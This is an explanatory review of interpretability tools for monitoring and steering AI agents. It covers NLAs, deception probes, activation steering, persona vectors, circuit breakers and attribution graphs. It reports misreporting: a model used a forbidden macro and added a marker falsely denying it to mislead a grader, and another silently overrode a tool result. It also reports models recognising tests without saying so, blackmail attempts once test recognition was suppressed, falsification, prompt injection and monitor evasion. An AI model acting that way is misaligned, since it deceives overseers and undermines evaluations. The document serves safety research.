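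NLAs can also help distinguish deception from other faults in an agent. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. An attribution graph supported the same account.

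In a more worrying example from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro even though its instructions forbade them, and added a marker to its code claiming that it hadn't. Its written output contained no reasoning about a grader, but in the NLA descriptions, the marker was a way to mislead one.

### Unstated test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves in situations where it could do harm. If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour in use. The Decoder reports that in the earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took covert actions more often when the researchers removed signs of test recognition from the models' reasoning, and less often when they added them. A text monitor can only detect this recognition if the model writes it down.

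Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations without saying so. They ran seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations, picked 50 random tokens from Opus's responses in each transcript, and had an NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded every description for signs that Opus recognised an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model 97% of the time. The researchers flagged a transcript if at least one of its descriptions was graded positive.

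In one blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him. In the example the researchers describe, it never mentioned a test, but one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in any transcript. The blackmail evaluation was the only one in which the model said it recognized a test in more than 5% of transcripts.

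The 5% mark is close to the noise level. The NLA flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) of ordinary coding work by Anthropic staff. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 14%, so an evaluation at 6% may not differ from normal use. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, which suggests that the NLA sometimes flags a conversation because evaluations are its topic, rather than because the model believes it is being evaluated. The clearest results are well above this level. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, gives a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, where some descriptions include the benchmark's name.

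Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect this. Steering the model toward or away from test recognition raised or lowered the NLA measure, as expected. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were too small to rule out chance. These checks support using the measure to compare evaluations, but not treating it as the probability that the model recognises a test, particularly as it depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA measure showed less recognition than the model's own text did, because the sample often missed the short passage where the model mentioned being tested.

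### The Jacobian lens and the cost of each tool

Anthropic's researchers have also developed the Jacobian lens, which gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. To find these directions, they calculate how small changes in an activation affect the model's later computation and average the results over 1,000 prompts. An activation that scores high on the direction for "fake" makes the model more likely to say "fake" later, though it may never do so. In a blackmail scenario, the lens showed "leverage" and "fake" before the model had written anything.

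The researchers also used the lens to change the model's behaviour. After they removed 28 directions related to test recognition, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. A developer reading only the original transcripts would have found no blackmail, because the model attempted none in those runs. But the lens can only detect concepts that fit a single vocabulary item, and its developers concede that well-practised misbehaviour may not involve the concepts it detects.

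NLAs are too slow to monitor an agent while it works. Each description takes about 500 tokens of output, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, and an agent's trajectory can easily exceed 10,000 tokens. Anthropic uses NLAs in audits before release, where researchers can choose which passages to examine. The Jacobian lens needs far less computation per token once its directions have been computed, but its published uses are also in research and auditing. Of the methods discussed in this section, only linear probes run on live traffic, as in OpenAI's Layer 0, and OpenAI has not said whether those probes are meant to detect deception.

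### Deception probes

A deception probe is trained to separate deceptive responses from honest ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) designed one, which *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes and tests, that needs only one question. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ask the model "Are you being deceptive?" and subtract its activation for the answer "No" from its activation for "Yes". They determined the sign of the resulting direction by experiment, and it is the opposite of what one would expect, so the wording of the question is a poor guide to what the direction measures.

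*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares this single-question probe with two others from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, including one called Roleplay. The Roleplay probe scored 0.94 on one measure and 0.39 on another, while the single-question probe scored 0.20 and 0.96. Probes meant to detect the same behaviour were evidently responding to different things.

A probe's training data can cause this. If most of the deceptive examples involve playing a character, the probe may learn to detect characters and then flag a novelist's harmless dialogue. To avoid such shortcuts, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* proposes a probe trained on basic facts, such as city locations and chemical symbols, with answers that conflict with the model's instructions.

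*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the design of the system prompt accounts for 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The training data, the layer and the method of combining token scores mattered much less. Using the single best probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by only 0.032. Using the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108, but that figure is an upper bound because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. Tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer could achieve much of this gain when the kind of deception is known beforehand. A developer could prepare this way to catch an agent falsifying test results, but could not choose a matching probe for a kind of deception that nobody had anticipated.

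*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents under pressure, provides the results closest to an agent's work. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts of Google's Gemini. With a threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of trajectories containing falsification, but only 18.9% at a 1% threshold setting. A combined detector that also covered concealment and equivocation detected 35.9% at the 2% setting. Most of the deceptive examples involved falsification, so there is less evidence about the other two.

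*AgentDecept* fed Gemini's transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The signal must therefore have been in the text, and GLM's layers made it easier for a simple classifier to use. This method is useful for a company that can't access the internals of the model it uses, but the result doesn't show that activations reveal anything a transcript conceals.

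### The information ceiling

Gao turns this point into a general argument. Call everything an observer can see O, and the model's activation A. If the model computes A from O alone, without any randomness, then A = f(O), where f stands for the model's fixed computation. Let Y be whatever the monitor is trying to predict, such as whether the agent will falsify a result. Then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Once we know the text O, the activation A gives no further information about Y. Because A = f(O), any rule h(A) that uses the activation is the same as the rule h(f(O)), which uses only the text. An observer with unlimited computing power who can use any rule can therefore do at least as well with O as with A.

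Activations can still be useful to real monitors because those monitors are limited. A small probe may detect in one step what a text monitor would miss, or would need much more compute or training data to detect. When activations help an observer who has the whole text, they do so by saving compute or training data, or by making up for the observer's limited skill.

The function f also includes the model's weights, so the ceiling is less restrictive than it first appears. Suppose a developer has accidentally trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The transcript of an ordinary conversation may contain no clue to that goal, and a text monitor built on another model lacks the weights that encode it. An unlimited observer could learn how this model behaves from enough examples. In practice, reading the activations may be the only feasible way to do so, even though under the formula they carry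 no extra information.

The conclusion changes if the observer sees only part of the text, because activations can then supply information that the visible text does not contain. Suppose half of an agent's tasks come with a hidden instruction to conceal an error, and the visible answer is the same with or without it. An observer who reads just the answer can only guess which tasks included the instruction. An activation computed partly from the instruction may reveal which tasks they were.

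This happens in practice with OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, users normally see final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, but not the full chain of thought, which may contain information that the answer leaves out. A customer could therefore learn something new from activation scores, but only if OpenAI supplied them. OpenAI has the full text, so for its own monitoring the advantage of activation scores is again one of cost or skill.

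Partial observation can also make an experiment misleading. In OpenAI's tests of monitor evasion, researchers instruct the model to carry out a hidden side task, then delete the instruction from the transcript before the text monitor reads it. The deletion makes sense because a misaligned agent in real use would receive no such instruction. But a probe tested on activations from the original run might outperform the text monitor by detecting the deleted instruction. To make the comparison fair, the researchers could run the edited transcript through the model again and probe the new activations.

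### Measuring what activations add

Some studies measure the benefit directly by comparing a monitor that reads only text with one that also has access to activations. The difference is called the black-to-white performance boost, after "black-box" and "white-box" access. If a text monitor catches 60 of 100 deceptive responses, and 66 at the same false-alarm rate when it also receives a probe's scores, the boost is six percentage points. The boost depends as much on the strength of the text monitor as on the probe, so the same probe would look much less valuable if the text monitor caught 70 without the scores. Gao, whose audit compares activation and text monitors at fixed false-alarm budgets, warns that such a gain is not evidence of privileged information.

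The Opus 4.6 audit lacks a comparison of this kind. The obvious black-box alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work too. They prefer NLAs because a follow-up question relies on an honest answer and lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, when the researchers want to know what it had recognised at the time. Both reasons are sensible, but without a comparison we don't know how much recognition the question would have missed.

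Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two kinds of access in another experiment. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One such bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. An auditing agent had to discover why the model behaved as it did. The Decoder reports that agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% of runs without access to the training data, while agents that could only talk to the model almost never did.

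A 12% success rate is low, but it is a gain in a case where reading activations should help most, because the hidden goal is in the weights and an ordinary transcript shows little sign of it. The result also depended on the layer. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but did not connect them to reward models.

When the agents could search the training data, the benefit of the NLA depended on which data they had. With only the data from the first stage of training, which included the documents describing the biases, they usually found the answer by searching, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA did help when they had the data from every stage. The relevant documents were still available to them, but they tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages and searched mainly there, so the NLA probably made up for a poor search strategy.

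## The case for changing activations while an agent runs

If a monitor only reports a problem, someone or something else must act on the report, and the agent may finish the harmful action first. Some researchers therefore want the runtime layer to correct the model's computation so that its next action is safer. The correction takes effect within the same step, without waiting for a person. It may also let the agent continue the harmless part of its task, which a forced stop would prevent.

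Changing a model's activations was part of representation engineering from the start. Zou and colleagues wanted to use their directions on problems such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to agents that work through a computer's command line. They object that most guardrails sit outside the model and rely on written rules, so the guardrails have little control over what the agent does at each step.

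### Four operations

Let r be a direction of length 1 and x an activation with the score x·r. In general form, adding the direction at strength a gives x + a·r, and removing it gives x − (x·r)r. A negative a pushes the model away from the property. A third operation limits the score by setting a ceiling c:

x − max(x·r − c, 0)r

If the score is below c, the maximum is zero and nothing changes. Replacing max with min makes c a floor instead of a ceiling. Any of these operations can also be made conditional on a probe. For example, conditional adding is x + g·a·r, where g is 1 when the probe fires and 0 otherwise.

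The earlier example had a harmfulness direction and an activation that scored 2.2. Suppose another activation, from a harmless request, scores 0.5.

| Operation | 2.2 becomes | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, with a = −1 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Removing | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling at 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Adding with a = −1 only if the score exceeds 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Recent methods tend to use the ceiling and the conditional version because both leave the harmless activation unchanged. But if the probe misses a harmful step, a conditional method doesn't correct the model, and if the probe wrongly flags a harmless step, the method alters the computation behind that step.

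### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), a later paper by Zou and others, moves the intervention into training, so nobody has to steer the model while it runs. Training pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from those the original model would have had, and keeps them close to the original on ordinary text and refusals. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, its later layers receive activations they can't use to continue, and the answer breaks down.

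The two training goals conflict. When the researchers dropped the part of the training that preserves refusals, the model resisted attacks better but lost some of its ordinary ability. They also found that the disruption is visible in the activations, and suggest using a probe to detect it, stop the output and tell the user why. This would be especially useful in an agent, because its output may be a command, which a computer might run even if it is broken. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later found that the robustness claims may be overstated when an attacker has full access to the model.

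### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). To extract one, researchers run the model under pairs of opposite instructions. For the trait "evil", for example, *Steering at the Source* (2026) pairs a system prompt for malicious answers with one for ethical, helpful answers.

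A developer can subtract the vector while the model runs. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. The developer removes the vector after fine-tuning. Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

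Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested what else preventative steering changes. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that teaches hallucination or sycophancy, and varied the strength of the steering vector. This changed MMLU scores by at most 2.1 percentage points but changed the models' refusals a great deal. With the hallucination vector at full strength, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard test, fell from 61% to 22% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 6% on Qwen2.5-14B. The models still hallucinated in at least 70% of cases, so the vector affected refusal more than hallucination.

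That side effect was welcome, though some of it probably only repaired damage, since fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal in the first place. The sycophancy vector had worse side effects. On Llama, it raised the HarmBench rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. On Qwen2.5-14B, it left that rate at 48%, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%, which a developer who ran only HarmBench would have missed. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the small shifts may be noise.

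The tests of subtraction at runtime measured only the trait and the coherence of the text. Subtraction kept both traits below 6% in all three models. Coherence stayed above 89% except in Llama with the hallucination vector, where it fell to 40%. The tests did not cover refusals of harmful or harmless requests, so runtime subtraction could have similar side effects that they would not detect.

### The assistant axis

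In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) look for a single direction that separates a chat model's usual character from all the others it can play. They had three open models act out 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The assistant axis is the model's average activation when it behaves normally minus the average over the roles. A high score on this axis means the model is acting as the assistant its developer trained.

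Models drifted down this axis in long conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and when users pressed the models about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. A low score makes harmful answers more likely, but not certain. For example, a model playing an angel scores about as low as one playing a demon but gives fewer harmful answers.

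Activation capping keeps the score from falling below a minimum. Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of scores from their role-playing data and applied it at every token. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama. On 1,100 prompts that use a persona to get harmful answers, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In the replayed conversation, the capped Llama identified the user's distress.

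Without capping, these prompts worked between 65% and 88% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers also picked the layers and the floor by comparing results on the same tests, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The four tests are a weak check for unwanted refusals because they don't contain harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. When the researchers steered toward the assistant without a floor, refusals rose slightly in some models, though the models more often answered in a harmless way.

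The floor sits close to the average score of a normal reply. If normal scores scatter evenly around that average, capping adjusts about half of them, so it makes frequent small corrections more than rare emergency ones. A floor set in one setting may also be wrong in another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. A model's normal activations in another language may fall below the English floor, and capping would then raise them needlessly.

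Coding agents may benefit less, because the models drifted only slightly in conversations about coding and stayed within their normal range. An agent that deletes the wrong files while behaving like a diligent assistant could score well on this axis throughout.

### Correcting unwanted refusals

Steering can also make a model refuse less. *EmoRSS* targets harmless requests that a model refuses because the user sounds upset. It takes the refusal direction from a probe and picks the 32 features of a trained dictionary most aligned with it. It then compares the same requests with and without an emotional opening, averages the change in those features, and converts the result back into a vector. During use, it subtracts a multiple of this vector from the activations at the last input position.

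The refusal rate for harmless emotional requests fell from 21.35% to 7.29% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 22.91% to 7.29% on Qwen3-8B, the two models tested. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at zero on Llama and rose from 0.52% to 2.08% on Qwen. Ordinary ability, as measured by MMLU, rose from 58.4% to 60.3% on Llama but fell from 65.0% to 61.5% on Qwen.

The size of the correction is a reason to doubt that the method only reverses the effect of emotional wording. If it did, subtracting the measured shift once should be about enough, but that reduced refusals by just 2.6 points on Llama and 4.9 on Qwen. The headline results required subtracting 20 times the shift on Llama and 10 times on Qwen. This lowered Llama's refusal rate to 7.29%, well below the 17.19% it refused when the same requests had no emotional wording, so the method was also making the model less inclined to refuse in general.

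Control experiments matter because any large enough push changes a model's output. On Qwen, pushing activations along the single refusal direction raised refusals of harmless requests by 2.6 points, the same as pushing them in a random direction. A push confined to the 32 features raised refusals by 5.5 points. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which uses ready-made vectors for critical roles to reduce sycophancy, also compares each vector with ten random ones at the same strength.

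The dictionary step also protects the model's other abilities. When *EmoRSS* left it out, Llama refused only 1.56% of harmless requests, but its MMLU score dropped to 24.1%, about what guessing among four options would give. This version would have looked best to a developer who tracked only refusals.

### Steering an agent step by step

All the tests so far used chat. The system in *Agent MechSuits*, earlier called AgentLens, steers agents while they issue commands. Before each action, a linear probe reads the activation at the last token of everything the agent has seen and done. If the probe classifies the step as harmless, the agent continues; otherwise, the system steers the model before it writes the next command.

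Luo and colleagues build the steering vector from the same probe. They take the ten activation entries that matter most to the probe's decision and add the same amount, α, to each at every token. This vector differs from the probe's own direction. All ten entries move the same way, even though some may count toward harm and others against it. The probe's weights therefore don't determine whether α should be positive or negative, so the researchers chose the sign by trying both on training examples.

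A second language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, searches for the right α at each flagged step. It tries a value, reads the resulting command, scores it for safety and usefulness, and tries again. The search took about eight attempts on average. The best values averaged 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 59 for Gemma-2-9B, so a developer can infer almost nothing about the right strength for one model from the strength that suits another.

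Averaged over three small open models, the share of harmful steps the agents carried out fell from 86% to 13%. Simpler steering in the style of Zou and colleagues left it at about 63%, and a written safety reminder left it at about 65%. Each test used one step from each malicious task held back for testing, at most about 40 steps per model, so a single case can move a model's result by several points. The language model also picked the best of several commands, so some of the improvement may come from that choice rather than from the steering.

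Steering made the agents much worse at producing coherent text. Their output collapsed into repetition or broke off mid-sentence in 18.5% of cases, compared with 2.2% without steering. On Llama, the rate with steering was 28%. All of these cases were harmful steps, so the results don't show how much steering degrades the output when the probe fires on a harmless step.

In an earlier attempt, *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) added probe directions to the activations of three fine-tuned agents. All three refused harmful tasks more often, but two also refused more of the harmless ones, and the paper concludes that this kind of steering is not practical.

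Luo and colleagues also tested prompt injection. When they applied the steering themselves at the step where the injected text arrived, the attacks' success rate fell from 86.7% to 6.7%, and no outputs collapsed. But the probe did not fire reliably on these attacks, so the system would often have failed to apply the steering on its own.

The best time to steer an agent may also depend on the task. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) describes TACT, a method that steers coding agents away from thinking too long or acting too soon, and argues that the value of steering can change between stages of a task. The paper proposes choosing among several steering policies at every turn and learning from the outcome of whole tasks.

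The results for persona vectors, capping, EmoRSS and Agent MechSuits all come from experiments on open models. Lu and colleagues describe putting capping into production as an open challenge, and Luo and colleagues say their system should not serve as a standalone safeguard in production. The probes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run in practice are detectors that don't change activations.

### The intervention paradox

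The main objection is that interrupting an agent may not help, even when its failure can be predicted. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the task will fail. The critic's AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

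On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to about 38%. Qwen-3-8B lost 2.3 points under the best variant, and GLM-4.7 had no net change. All the losses came from interventions in the first two steps, on tasks where the agent would have succeeded immediately. Undoing a single action often made the agent abandon a correct answer and start searching.

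The critic's errors explain little of the drop in success. Qwen succeeded 57% of the time without intervention and 51% of the time with the critic's interventions. It succeeded 49% of the time under a policy that intervened equally often without using the critic.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with a short calculation. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. The success rate changes by

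p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen failed about 89% of the time. The interventions turned about 12% of its failures into successes and about 56% of its successes into failures, so they would help overall only if the failure rate was above 0.56/0.68, or 82%. Qwen failed more often than that and had few successes to lose, so the formula predicted a gain, and the full test found one of 2.8 points.

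Even if the system had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, the three models would have gained only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running each task twice and having a perfect judge keep the better result would have gained them 7 to 11 points. A safety layer often can't use that alternative, because running a task again doesn't restore a database the agent has deleted.

The study applies to steering only by analogy, because its critic reads text and its interventions don't change activations. Steering neither undoes the agent's actions nor gives it a warning to react to. But the collapsed outputs in *Agent MechSuits* show that steering can disrupt an agent in a different way, and a developer would have to measure r and d separately for steering.

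Another reply is that the formula gives a rescued task and a spoiled one equal weight, although they are seldom equally important in safety work. Suppose one task in 10,000 is harmful, and a steering system prevents 80% of the harmful ones but spoils 1% of the rest. In a million tasks, it prevents 80 harmful outcomes and spoils about 10,000 harmless tasks, or 125 for each harm prevented. Spoiling 125 tasks is justified if it prevents a wiped server, but not if it only prevents a rude message. The system would score badly under the original formula in either case, because the formula ignores how serious the harm is.

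Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before anyone switches on an intervention. A pilot this size can reveal serious disruption from steering, but if none of 50 harmless tasks goes wrong, the true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 6%. The pilot would also contain almost no naturally occurring harm, so a developer would have to construct harmful cases to measure how many the steering prevents.

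### Reading activations and correcting in words

A safety system can use a probe without steering the agent's activations. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach because a direction that predicts behaviour may not reliably control it. Its system, DART, targets attacks that spread a harmful task over several innocent-looking requests. DART measures how far each new message or tool result moves the agent's activation along a safety direction, and adds up the movements. With a threshold of 1, movements of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 would not raise an alarm individually, but their sum of 1.2 would. DART then finds the message or result that contributed most and adds a written reminder telling the agent not to carry out that step or the wider task.

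DART reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 84% to 25% across six models. The false-alarm rate averaged 12%, and the agents refused about 8% more of the harmless tasks. On a second set, which scattered a few harmful instructions among ordinary work, DART reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 52%, with no false alarms or extra refusals. It added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds to each step it monitored.

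DART detected every attack in the first set, but a quarter of them still succeeded. Better detection could not have stopped those attacks, because the agents went ahead despite the reminder. A written correction does at least stay in the transcript, where a text monitor or a person can see that the agent ignored it.

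## The case for circuit tracing in monitoring

A probe's score gives the person who receives its alarm little help in deciding what to do about the agent. Suppose a probe flags a coding agent that is about to run a command. The command may delete a customer's data, or it may be an ordinary "kill", which ends a stuck program, and the score could be the same in both cases. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes can detect an internal state that tends to accompany an error, but can't explain why the computation went wrong. On this view, an alarm is more useful if its recipient can see what caused it.

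Knowing the mechanism should also reveal when a detector relies on a coincidence. McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency" from a question about a food delivery and showed that their probe had been reacting to it, but this test requires someone to suspect the word first. Circuit tracing might identify such a word without a prior guess, because it works backward from a result through whatever the model used to produce it.

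### Building an attribution graph

A single neuron in a model's MLPs usually responds to several unrelated things, so a map of neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce their outputs. The transcoder consists of features, each of which reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones.

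When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, they add back the part of each MLP's output that the substitute misses. They also reuse the attention values from the original run, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected version then reproduces the original output exactly, but the added parts, called error nodes, have no interpretation.

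With attention frozen, one feature's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature with activation 3 has a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A "capital" feature with activation 2 has a connection of weight 0.4, and an error node contributes −0.1. The total input is

3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 2.2

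If the cut-off is 1, the "Austin" feature switches on at strength 2.2, and most of that came from "Texas".

Ameisen and colleagues trace the model's output tokens in this way, so their graphs don't explain why a probe fired. But a linear probe's score is also a weighted sum of an activation's components, so the same arithmetic should in principle trace the score back to the features that produced it.

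Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is to prune the graph. The pruning algorithm ignores the signs of the influences and converts them into shares of each node's total input. It then multiplies the shares along every path to the output. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to the output, that path has a strength of 0.3. Adding up the strengths of a node's paths gives its total influence. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence, which typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the connections.

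A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers label the features and group similar ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

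### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then recalled its capital.

The graph contains two routes to "Austin". In the first, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate features that prepare the model to name a capital. Both sets then activate features that promote "Austin". The second route is a shortcut that doesn't depend on the "Texas" step.

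Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the groups one at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

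Some of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. The intervention holds the altered activations in place up to a chosen layer, so certain effects on earlier features have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. The switch to Sacramento is good evidence by this standard, because a model that had only memorised "Austin" would not be expected to name the capital of California.

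A graph this clear would help someone decide how to respond to an alarm. If a probe flagged an agent's command to delete a folder, the graph might trace the command to the user's request to free up disk space, and no response would be needed. If the graph instead traced it to an instruction hidden in a web page, the person would need to stop the agent and remove the page from its context.

### What the graphs leave out

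Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Frozen attention is one cause of failure. The graph includes the information that attention carries from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first token. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B beside the correct option, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. This problem may be common with agents, since much of their work is finding the relevant line in a long context. After a prompt injection, an investigator would want to know why the agent treated a sentence in a document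 as an instruction, and the reason may depend on attention.

Error nodes cause another kind of failure. Ameisen and colleagues measured a reconstruction error of 21.7% in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the error can be much worse on unusual text. When they traced the model's refusal of an obfuscated request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error nodes, and they couldn't find where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for a safety tool, because dangerous inputs are often unusual.

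The graphs also show only active features. Sometimes the model answers a question because features for a familiar name have suppressed a "can't answer" feature, which therefore doesn't appear in the graph. A monitor would have the same problem if an agent carried out a harmful request because something had suppressed its tendency to refuse. Ameisen and colleagues can look for a missing feature by comparing similar prompts, but they need some idea of what is missing.

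Feature labels are also unreliable. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, where they could check every feature against all sums of two numbers below 100. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but from ordinary text examples alone, they had thought it detected any sum ending in 5. They expect such confusions to be worse among dozens of slightly different refusal features, which nobody can check against every possible case.

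### Why live tracing is hard

Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2025 that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words. At two hours per step, an agent task with 50 steps would take 100 hours to examine. If tracing succeeded as often as it did on Lindsey and colleagues' prompts, only about 12 of those steps would yield a useful graph.

A computer could do some of this reading, but producing the graphs also takes a lot of computation, and the amount needed for a complete graph grows with the number of active features in the prompt. Even at a hundred active features per token, a trajectory of 10,000 tokens has a million features to trace. Ameisen and colleagues can reduce the work by tracing the most influential features first and stopping early. But an agent's command may have dozens of tokens, each with its own graph, so a monitor would need a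 way to choose the token that matters, such as the name of the file the agent is about to delete.

The developer must also train a transcoder first. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. The training is done once for each model, but a developer who updates its model often may have to repeat it.

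### Classifying reasoning steps from their graphs

Zhao and colleagues avoided the human labour by using a classifier to analyse the graphs. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and built a graph for each step in the model's written reasoning. They summarised each graph as a list of numbers, including how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely the nodes were connected. They trained a standard classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

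The steps came from true-or-false logic problems, arithmetic problems and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. A program could check the logic and arithmetic steps. For GSM8K, a larger Llama model judged the steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of its judgments. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data. The last row gives the best result from methods that use the model's output probabilities or its activations without a graph.

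| Training data | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best method without a graph | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Within each task, the graphs contain information about errors that the other methods miss. Linear probes, for example, scored only 0.53 to 0.56. However, a classifier trained on one task usually did worse on a new task than the best method without a graph, and two of the six transfers fell below chance. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, so a single classifier can learn several kinds of error if it has seen examples of each. But an agent's mistakes are far more varied than arithmetic errors, and a developer couldn't collect examples of every kind.

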